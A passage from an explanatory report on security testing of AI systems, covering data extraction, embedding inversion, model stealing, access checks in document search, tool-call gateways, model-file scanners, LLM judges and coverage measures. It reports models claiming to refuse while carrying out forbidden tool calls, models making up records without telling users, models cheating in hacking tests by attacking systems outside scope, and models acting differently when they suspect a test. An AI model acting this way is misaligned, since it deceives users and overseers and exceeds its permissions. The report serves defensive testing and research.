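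The standard test also works poorly on chatbots, because they answer a message instead of continuing it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to continue a book from its opening words, then kept asking for more. Two of the models needed a jailbreak first. The researchers recovered large parts of some books, and in a few cases almost the whole text, but most attempts produced a tenth of the book or less. They didn't have the companies' training data, so they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance.

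Membership inference can't replace extraction testing. Hayes and colleagues found that, of the 1,000 texts LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were in it. But even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Reconstructing inputs from a model's numbers

Model inversion recovers the features that a class of training records shares, rather than any individual record. If a face recogniser has one class per person, a tester can start with a blank image, use the gradient to adjust it so that the model becomes more confident it shows a particular person, and then compare the result with photographs of that person. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has ready-made attacks for inversion, membership inference and model theft, according to the OWASP AI Exchange.

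Embeddings can leak text too. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and many companies store embeddings so that an AI system can search their documents. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to take direct read access to the stored embeddings, as if someone had stolen a backup, and try to reconstruct the text. (Whether the search tool shows users documents they shouldn't see is a separate test of the software.)

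In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) reconstructed texts from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, so these rates may not hold for whole documents. The method they adapted originally needed five million text-embedding pairs for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids this requirement and reports leakage rates above 80% on the Enron emails.

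### Stealing a model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals of model extraction. One is accuracy, which means the copy does the job as well as the original, and the other is fidelity, which means the copy gives the same outputs, including the same mistakes. Testers can measure fidelity by how often the two models agree on new inputs.

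A tester can copy a model's behaviour by training a surrogate on its outputs, as in black-box evasion tests. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers imitated commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300, including about $88 for queries to OpenAI and $68 for queries to Cohere. A thief can also steal just the settings that control how a language model chooses its next word. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) estimates that this takes up to 400,000 very short queries and costs $0.80 to $40 in total, depending on the model.

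Recovering a model's actual parameters is harder, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for the last layer of some OpenAI models. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width.

Take a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its scores are always a × (1, 0, 2, 1) + b × (0, 1, 1, 3), where a and b depend on the prompt and the two lists are the layer's parameters. Three prompts might give these scores:

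(1, 1, 3, 4), (2, 1, 5, 5) and (1, 2, 4, 7)

The third set is three times the first minus the second, so it adds no information. A tester who sees only the scores can conclude that the width is 2. The first two sets also reveal the layer's parameters, except that the tester can't tell how the two original lists were mixed.

Slightly more than 2,048 full sets of scores were enough to find the width of Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Commercial services showed scores for only the few most likely tokens, but they let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could recover the full set by raising the scores of different tokens in turn, though this took many more queries.

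Researchers extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the model's width for under $200 and estimated that extracting the whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The last layer is a small part of a language model, and earlier methods that recover entire small networks don't scale to models of this size.

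### Who can run these tests, and what a failure proves

Hayes and colleagues needed thousands of models to study membership inference properly, and none had much more than a billion parameters. Banaei and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the four trillion tokens of training before the stage they studied. LiRA works best with dozens of comparison models or more, but almost nobody except the developer could train even one for the largest commercial models.

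Outside testers usually can't see the training data or plant canaries in it. They can look for long passages of memorised text, which are evidence in themselves, or test a whole collection if they have similar texts that the developer never used for comparison. An author, for example, might compare published books with unpublished drafts from the same years. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard, includes confidentiality testing, but requiring a test doesn't give outside testers access to the training data.

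As with evasion tests, a failed attack may have been too weak. A tester who had used only the loss attack on CIFAR-10 would have missed all the members that LiRA later identified. Mitchell and colleagues call a low-leakage audit "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for privacy and recommend differentially private training as well. The guarantee from this training covers even attacks not yet invented, provided that the code meets the proof's assumptions.

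## How is the software around the model tested?

A chatbot can leak a document that was never in its training data. When a chatbot answers questions about a company's files, a search program adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. If the program retrieves a passage that the user has no right to see, privacy-preserving training won't prevent the leak. Other software carries out the model's commands, loads its files and runs the server, and testers have to attack all of these components.

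### Refusal and enforcement

If an employee asks an assistant for a colleague's salary and it replies that it can't share that, the software may have withheld the figure from the model, or the model may have received the figure in its prompt and left it out of its reply. A tester who reads only the reply can't tell which happened, so the test gives no evidence that the software restricts access to salaries.

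A model can refuse a request in its reply while carrying it out through tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools for work in fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, then asked for things the rules forbade. One model called the tools that fetched and exported the data while replying that it had to follow data protection protocols. All six models sometimes did this, and it happened 219 times even when their instructions told them to check that each action was authorised. Software that blocked the forbidden calls reduced leaks, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

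Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matching requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in ordinary chat, 10% to 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

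SC Media recommends testing as if the model would go along with every forbidden request, to find out whether anything else would stop it.

### Checking what the document index returns

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a junior developer who asks an assistant about a project's financial risks and gets material from a restricted file on salaries. The assistant searches an index, which ranks passages by how closely they match the question. The ranking might look like this:

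| Passage | Match with the question | May the developer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Project risk register | 0.84 | Yes |
| Salary plan | 0.81 | No |
| Project budget | 0.77 | Yes |
| Canteen menu | 0.12 | Yes |

An index that returns everything above 0.7 will return the salary plan, because a good match has nothing to do with permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the correct rule roughly like this:

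return d only if relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here q is the question, d the document, u the user, θ (theta) the threshold and P the access policy.

To test this, the tester writes a fake salary plan, gives only the personnel department access to it, and lets the company's normal process add it to the index. The tester then logs in as a junior developer, sends the question straight to the index, and reads the returned passages before they reach a model. If any come from the salary plan, the system fails the test. By OWASP AI Exchange's reasoning, it fails even if the model would not have used the passage, because the data has already left the area where the access rules protect it.

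The tester repeats the question from a personnel account, which should get the plan. Without this check, an index that returned nothing to anyone would pass. The tester then withdraws that account's access and asks again. Later, the tester deletes the file and asks once more. These repeats are needed because the index or a cache may still hold an old copy.

Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, ran 300 queries of this kind on an index shared by three invented departments. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one passage from the wrong department. With the check, none did, and searches took about 19 milliseconds longer. The check also held against 90 prompt injections, because the model plays no part in deciding who may read what.

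An access check can make a search useless if it runs only after the index has picked the best matches. If the index picks five passages and all five belong to other departments, the check removes them all and the user gets nothing. In Arceo and Narsing's test of this setup, the share of relevant passages that reached the user fell from 100% with 100 passages in the index to 0.2% with 50,000. Testers therefore need to measure whether people can still find their own documents.

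The check also depends on correct labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, describes one that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the document labels were wrong.

The code that reads confidentiality labels can be faulty even when the labels are correct. In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat processed emails marked confidential despite a policy meant to prevent it. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the error affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but apparently no others. Testing with one labelled email in each folder would probably have found it. Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* reports that Microsoft maintained nobody saw information they weren't authorised to see.

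### Sending forged tool calls

Testers send forged commands to the gateway, the software that receives a model's tool calls and decides whether to run them. For the junior developer's assistant, they might try these:

| Forged call | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Read the developer's own calendar | Allow |
| Read the finance director's mailbox | Block |
| Email an internal file to an outside address | Block, or ask the user |
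| Make a payment with the approval field empty | Block |
| Make a payment with "skip_approval" in the approval field | Block |

The first call checks that the gateway works at all. The last call uses a value from Gupta and colleagues' list of unsafe calls to expose a gateway that checks only whether the field is filled in. The tester also checks the outgoing mail and the payment records, because a gateway could report an error after the email has gone out.

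Arceo and Narsing warn that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. The tester should therefore send the same calls on behalf of two users with different rights. If both can read the director's mailbox, the gateway may not be checking which user made the request. The tester should also send the calls from outside the official app, because an attacker can modify the app to skip any check that runs inside it.

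### Scanning model files

Pickle, a common format for storing Python data, can contain instructions as well as numbers. Someone who loads a malicious Pickle file may run an attacker's program before even using the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle files in 9.3% of about 10,000 popular model repositories created in the year to June 2026.

Scanners look for dangerous instructions without loading the file. Qin and colleagues ran three existing scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones:

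| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |

The last two columns count only the files each scanner could scan. PickleScan's 0% therefore leaves out seven malicious files that none of the three tools could scan. A user should treat an unscanned file as unsafe. Fickling flagged almost everything, so its alarms barely help distinguish malicious files from safe ones.

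Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, uses a language model to judge what a file's instructions are for. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. But the researchers assembled the test files themselves, and the result depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, most of which were harmless demonstrations of an attack. An attacker could also try prompt injection on the scanner, and the researchers tested this only briefly. None of the four scanners checks for backdoors in a model's weights.

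Safer formats hold only data, but the program that reads them can still have flaws. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes one in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file that declared more data than it contained could make Ollama read past the end of its memory buffer. An attacker could use this to get passwords for other services and parts of other users' conversations.

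### Fuzzing file readers and libraries

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or memory errors. To fuzz a file reader, a tester can take a valid model file and change its declared sizes and positions thousands of times. A size mismatch like the one in the Ollama case is an obvious thing to test.

The libraries that do a model's arithmetic are harder to fuzz, because they reject most random inputs immediately. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, wrote down the rules that valid inputs must satisfy. For a convolution, an operation that slides a small filter across an image, the main rule is

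output size = (input size + 2P - D(K - 1) - 1)/S + 1

where P is the padding around the image, D the spacing within the filter, K the filter's size and S the step. A solver finds values that fit, such as an input size of 128 with P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, which give an output size of 126. The program then forbids one of those values and solves again, so that each test differs from the last. It runs every test under a tool that monitors memory.

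This testing found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven involved illegal memory access, and five of those caused no crash or error message, so a tester watching only for crashes would have missed them. Li and colleagues don't show that anyone could exploit these bugs. An outsider usually can't choose the filter size in somebody else's model, although a service that runs uploaded models lets them do so.

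Different fuzzers find different bugs. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) reports 27 bugs in TensorFlow, 16 of which were already present in a version that two earlier fuzzers had tested. Most of the 27 came from missing input checks, so testers need invalid inputs as well as valid ones. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a new fuzzer that found 25 crashes in a recent version of PyTorch, while the best older tool in the comparison found seven. On an earlier version of PyTorch, the new fuzzer found 22 and a specialised tool found 24.

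Developers confirmed about 87% of the bugs found by fuzzing and reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025).

### Scanning agent skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, scripts and settings that an agent uses to do a task, such as publishing a blog post. Agents follow these instructions with whatever access they have, so a malicious sentence can do as much harm as malicious code.

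*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) compares its own scanner with three others, recording which skills each scanner flagged and whether any of its alarms pointed at the planted injection. The table shows the results on 165 skills from an independent benchmark. Results are given as ranges where alarms were too vague to match to the injection with certainty. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

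| Scanner | Skills flagged | Injections located | Share of flagged skills with the injection located | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Scanner (Cisco), fixed rules | 0.6% | 0.6% | 100% (one skill) | $0 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA), fixed rules | 80.0% | 30-32% | 37-39% | $0 |
| Skill Scanner with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 79% | 79% | $0.05 |
| SkillSpector with Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% | $0.14 |
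| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) with Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.8% | 47-86% | 49-89% | $0.14 |
| SkillSecurer with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0.09 |

Using fixed rules, SkillSpector flagged four out of five skills, but most of its alarms were about something other than the injection. A developer who fixed only what it reported would usually have left the injection in place. Even some scanners that used a language model flagged skills for unrelated reasons.

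SkillSecurer beat SkillSpector by only two skills. Mecca and colleagues also chose Claude Sonnet 5 because it had worked best with SkillSecurer on these skills. On a second set of 180 skills, SkillSecurer again located every injection and SkillSpector located about 99%, but the researchers had built that set from skills in which their own detector found nothing wrong. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer located 97.0% of the injections in the first set and 91.7% in the second.

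These skills all contained injections, so they can't be used to measure how often a scanner raises false alarms. SkillSecurer also flagged 168 of 954 popular public skills. Three reviewers examined 100 of its findings in the public skills, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 84 as real weaknesses, though not deliberate attacks.

Mecca and colleagues then attacked five of the flagged skills using six models, and 13 of the 30 attempts worked. All six models identified the danger in two of the skills, but some still carried out the attack. After SkillSecurer rewrote the skills, three attempts still worked. In two of these, the new warning was in a troubleshooting section that the agent never reached.

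### Finding vulnerable AI servers

Security teams usually find outdated software by identifying each program on a network and looking up its version number in a list of known flaws. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AI-Infra-Guard, explains why this often fails for AI software.

Many of the programs are too new to appear in the usual databases. Their version numbers may also be impossible to compare. If a flaw affects every version before 0.8.0, a scanner has to check whether the installed version is older, but some projects use build numbers such as b7824, development labels such as 2.3.dev, or just "latest".

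AI-Infra-Guard has its own rules for recognising 75 AI programs, and it converts odd version labels into numbers. It treats "latest" as newer than any numbered version. That may be right on the day of installation, but a server that nobody has updated for a year could still be labelled "latest" and look safe.

The scanner also sorts its findings by strength of evidence. A verified finding means the scanner detected the problem directly, for example by requesting a settings file that should be private and receiving it. A version-based finding relies on the program's version number. An inferred finding means only that the program is known to have the flaw, and 87 of the 1,443 vulnerability rules work this way. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the rules are right.

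Some of the worst problems don't depend on the software version. Researchers found about 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could use without a password, according to TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide*. Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer by default, so the owners had changed the setting. Updating Ollama wouldn't have protected them.

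### What conventional testers already do well

Conventional security testers are well prepared for much of this work. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that in August 2026 attackers were stealing passwords and other secrets through MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning projects. They used server-side request forgery, tricking a server into contacting internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. Web testers routinely look for the flaw that allows this, and they need no knowledge of machine learning to find it.

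The index and gateway tests mostly require logging in as one user and trying to open another's files, which testers have long experience of doing. The results are easier to judge than a chatbot's answers, because a restricted file, such as a salary plan, is either on the list of returned files or not. An access check that follows fixed rules should give the same answer every time, so testers don't need the repeated runs that language models require.

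Organizations need to retest a system when it changes. SC Media gives the example of an assistant that passed its tests six months ago and has since gained three document collections and two connections to outside services. The original tests covered none of these additions.

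## How does a tester know whether an output is a security failure?

A tester can use a list of permissions to check whether an index leaked a salary plan, but for most outputs of an AI component nobody has written down the right answer, and working it out by hand is slow. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore* that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it, and that running and monitoring programs in isolation takes too long for large numbers of files. Because of this difficulty in determining the right answer, known as the oracle problem, testers often look for signs that something is wrong without knowing the right output.

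### Checking outputs against each other

Suppose a tester has to check a program that calculates sines but has no table of correct values. ETSI notes that the sine function repeats, so the outputs must satisfy two rules:

sin x = sin(x + 2π)

|sin x| = |sin(x + π)|

The tester can enter 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π and compare the results. If they differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong, though the tester doesn't know which. Testers call a rule like this a metamorphic relation. Both rules also hold for cosines, so a program that calculated cosines by mistake would pass every test based on them.

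A similar relation for a malware scanner g is that appending text to a program shouldn't change the verdict:

g(file + text) = g(file)

The earlier padding tests needed known malware, but this relation also works on files that no analyst has examined. A tester could pad 10,000 unlabelled programs and send an analyst only those whose verdict changes. But a scanner would also pass if it called everything harmless, or if it was wrong about a file both before and after the padding. Some installers are exceptions to the relation because they read data from the end of their own file, so extra text can change what they do.

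ETSI considers finding good relations the hard part, because each usually applies to only one kind of problem. For an assistant that searches company files, one useful relation is that changing a document the user isn't allowed to read shouldn't change the answer.

### Comparing many runs

A language model's answers vary, so a tester can't check that last relation by comparing just two of them and needs a statistical oracle, which compares many. The tester could ask about a project's finances 200 times, raise the salaries in the restricted plan, and ask another 200 times. Suppose 60 of the first 200 answers and 90 of the second 200 advise cutting staff costs. If the plan had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about once in 500 such comparisons, so the plan is probably influencing the answers.

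The result is a probability, so it cannot settle whether the system leaks. A tester who ran 500 comparisons on a system with no leak would expect about one false alarm of this size. The method also depends on what the tester counts. If the salaries affected only the advice on project deadlines, counting remarks about staff costs would miss the effect.

### Comparing models

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems that do the same job. If one scanner classifies a file as malicious and another classifies it as harmless, one of them is wrong, and an analyst can find out which.

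DeepXplore searches for such disagreements. It starts with an unlabelled input on which the models agree, such as a picture of a car. It uses the models' gradients to change the picture so that one model becomes less confident that the picture shows a car while another stays confident. It also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive. The tester can limit the changes to keep the inputs realistic.

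Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 models trained on five datasets, including Android and PDF malware. It found thousands of errors, averaging less than a second each on an ordinary laptop. One self-driving network correctly turned left for one picture but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. If two scanners each misclassified 4% of files and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 0.16% of files. But two scanners trained on the same public feed may both have learned to treat text from a certain video game as a sign that a file is safe. In the worst case, they misclassify the same 4% of files, and comparing their outputs reveals none of the errors.

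Comparing two models' outputs won't reveal an attack that fools both in the same way. ETSI's explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models applies here too. Models can learn the same fragile features from their data, and their gradients can point in similar directions.

Comparison works better for the software that does a model's arithmetic, because two libraries should give almost the same result for the same calculation. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) cites a study in which 5% to 27% of the oracles in tests of deep-learning libraries used this method.

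### Checking what an agent did

With agents, testers can often check actions instead of interpreting text, for example by searching a simulated outbox for a file that a planted email told the agent to send. They also need a log that the agent can't edit, because an agent that sends the file and then deletes the message leaves the same outbox as one that sent nothing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models made up replacement records without telling the user, so a check that only counted the records afterwards would have found nothing missing.

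The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills by hiding a string, called a flag, in a simulated environment for the model to find. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems outside the test. A correct flag from such a run wouldn't show that the model could break into the intended target. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. When asked, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, so asking them couldn't replace monitoring.

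### Language models as judges

Deciding whether a chatbot's answer gives real help with a crime requires reading the answer rather than checking an outbox. People can read a few hundred answers but not a few hundred thousand, so testers commonly use another language model as the judge.

Some comparisons of model judges with human reviewers look good. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with one human reviewer on 82.3% of 288 outputs and with another on 81.2%. The two reviewers agreed with each other on only 76.0%, so no judge could have averaged more than 88% agreement with them.

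Other judges do worse. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared the verdicts of three judges with those of two doctoral students in cybersecurity on 300 conversations. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86% on F1, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge raised fewer false alarms but agreed with people less often.

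For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models in five ways and had people label 6,642 outputs. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four specialised judges did only slightly better than chance. One of them correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's, so a judge's accuracy on one model may not carry over to another.

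This was a hard test, because people labelled only outputs that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, as well as any successes that the fifth judge had missed. The four judges also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful, or 22%, so most of the fifth judge's alarms were false. (The paper gives the figure as 78%, which contradicts its own counts.)

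A judge's mistakes can also raise an attack's reported success rate without the model's outputs being more harmful. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and testers usually count the request as a success if the judge flags any of the outputs. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless outputs at random, it would flag at least one in a set of 100 harmless outputs more than 99% of the time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

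Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### Judges that miss successful attacks

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 responses that Gemma-3-12B produced under nine kinds of attack. The judges labelled each response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

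| Judge | Responses labelled as compliance | Responses not labelled as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.4% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.2% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.9% | 32.6% |

As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B didn't find any successful attacks. Yet it agreed with the reference, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the responses, because most were clear refusals. A tester who looked only at overall agreement could have trusted this judge and declared an unsafe model safe.

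The three smallest judges mostly labelled successful attacks as evasions. Their instructions defined evasion as responding with fiction, role-play or educational overviews without giving harmful detail. Several of the attacks get the model to put harmful detail into those forms, and the small judges seem to have based their labels on the form.

The reference judge probably missed successes too. Human reviewers rated about 28% of responses as compliant, while the reference judge rated 15% of the same responses as compliant, but the sample had only 89 responses. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses the judge gave each label, which takes no extra work and would have revealed the zero immediately.

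### What a judge's errors do to the result

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a badly wrong total when successes are rare. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 10 succeed. The judge catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 49. The tester reports about 58 successes, and only about 15% of those are real.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total:

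true rate = (reported rate - false-alarm rate) / (catch rate - false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 - 0.05) / (0.9 - 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. But a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can ruin the correction. If the tester thought the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and at 6% the estimate would be negative.

A judge's errors distort the attack success rate less when successes are common, because missed successes and false alarms partly cancel out. *ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge wrongly flags about 12% of harmless conversations and misses about 15% of violations, and puts the resulting error in the attack success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. With those error rates, the error is that small only if the real success rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the real rate were 10%, the measured rate would be 19%.

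In the example with 1,000 attempts, a person could remove the false alarms by reading the 58 flagged outputs. The missed success is harder to find because it is among the about 942 outputs the judge passed. Reading 100 of those at random would give an 11% chance of finding it. If each of the 10 successes used a different weakness, the developer might fix nine weaknesses and release the system with the tenth.

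Testers can measure how often a judge misses harmful outputs by giving it examples that people have already confirmed as harmful. These should include the styles that the attacks under test produce, such as fiction or historical accounts. Otherwise a judge could do well on obviously harmful answers and still miss most of the successful attacks in the real test.

### Systems that recognise a test

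ETSI warned about systems deliberately designed to recognise test inputs, but current models often suspect a test without being designed to. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

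All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work. Their guesses about the test's purpose may help explain this. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured this, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it measured resistance to prompt injection. Telling a model what the test measured made a significant difference, but telling it only that it was in a test did not.

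A model that blocks an attack in a test may fail to block it in real use, and a model that fails the test may have misunderstood what the tester wanted. Testers can compare their results with records of real use and read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Reading the reasoning may become less reliable, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

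## How much testing is enough?

Testers of ordinary software often decide when to stop by measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If the tests cover 60% of the lines, they can't have exposed a bug in the other 40%. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, but low coverage shows where to test next. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, which does much the same arithmetic for every input, so researchers have tried to measure activity inside the network instead.

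### Coverage inside a network

The simplest measure is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore. A neuron is one of the network's units, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on some test) / (all neurons)

*DeepGauge* (2018) proposed a finer measure, k-multisection neuron coverage. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

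k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

An example network has three neurons whose outputs all ranged from 0 to 1 in training. The threshold is 0.5. With k set to 4, the network has 12 sections.

| Test file | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron coverage so far | 4-section coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 3/12 |
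| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3/3 | 7/12 |

Three files are enough for full neuron coverage, but they are not a thorough test. The 4-section measure is harder to satisfy, but each of these files scores 3/12 on it, because a single file puts each of the three neurons into one of its four sections. As *DeepGini* (2019) points out, almost all single tests get the same score, so a tester can't use the measure to choose between two of them.

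Surprise adequacy compares a test's whole pattern of outputs with the patterns from the training data. One version estimates how likely the pattern is given the training data, and another measures its distance from the training patterns. If the closest training file produced the outputs (0.6, 0.5, 0.3), file A is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 away from it. The idea is that good tests should differ from the training data. However, a file of random bytes might be very surprising without resembling anything an attacker would send.

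Coverage can also guide a search. A coverage-guided fuzzer picks a saved input, changes it slightly and runs it. If the changed input increases coverage, the fuzzer saves it for further changes. TensorFuzz does this for neural networks. It treats an input as increasing coverage if its neuron outputs are far enough from every set of outputs already stored. For a malware scanner, the tester could have the fuzzer add text to known malware and report any file that the scanner classifies as harmless. This method needs no gradient, but it saves inputs that produce new neuron activity even if they bring the scanner no closer to a mistake.

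### Why high coverage is weak evidence of security

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared eight coverage measures with two estimates of robustness, the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 models.

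Models with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust, with a weak negative correlation between coverage and the CLEVER robustness score (-0.16 to -0.29). The only positive correlation was also weak and appeared on only one of the two image sets. Retraining that raised coverage didn't reliably make a model more robust. Results varied by network type, and one family of models often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

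This evidence is limited because CLEVER is only an estimate. Dong and colleagues also ran the same test images through every model, so their main comparison shows that coverage is a poor way to rank models. It does not show whether coverage can identify which of two test sets is better at finding failures, which a tester may want to know.

The evidence on neuron coverage as a guide to testing is unfavourable. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes earlier work that found no correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural inputs the network misclassified. It also cites Harel-Canada and colleagues, whose searches found fewer test inputs when they took neuron coverage into account. A replication study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found coverage-driven testing less effective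 than gradient-based testing.

Dong and colleagues suggest that coverage measures may be too easy to satisfy. They also cite research showing that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions these measures count. A tester could visit every region once and still miss nearly all the adversarial examples.

### Coverage for language models

Neuron activity carries some information about attacks on language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found clear differences in neuron coverage between jailbreaks and normal questions, and used neuron activity to tell them apart with 93.61% accuracy. This may help operators detect attacks, but it gives testers no basis for deciding when to stop testing.

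In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a coverage measure designed for jailbreak tests. They argue that the older measures count a lot of activity unrelated to safety. Some are also impractical for language models because the tester would have to record every neuron's range over the full training data.

Wei and colleagues wanted a measure that rises when a tester adds effective jailbreaks but not when the tester adds paraphrases or harmless questions. They run a small set of harmful prompts through the model, record its internal numbers at one layer, and find the main directions in which those numbers vary. For a test prompt x, the activation along direction j is

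f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) - μ)

where h(x) is the list of internal numbers for the prompt, μ is the average over the harmful prompts and v_j is the direction. The coverage score depends on which directions, and which combinations of them, the test prompts activate.

Unlike the neuron-level measures, this measure gave high scores to good sets of jailbreaks in the experiments and rose little for redundant or invalid prompts. But the directions come from harmful prompts that the tester already has. A jailbreak that works because the model doesn't represent the request as harmful might add little to the score. The tester also needs access to the model's internal values, which rules out most outside testers of commercial models.

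### When no attack succeeds

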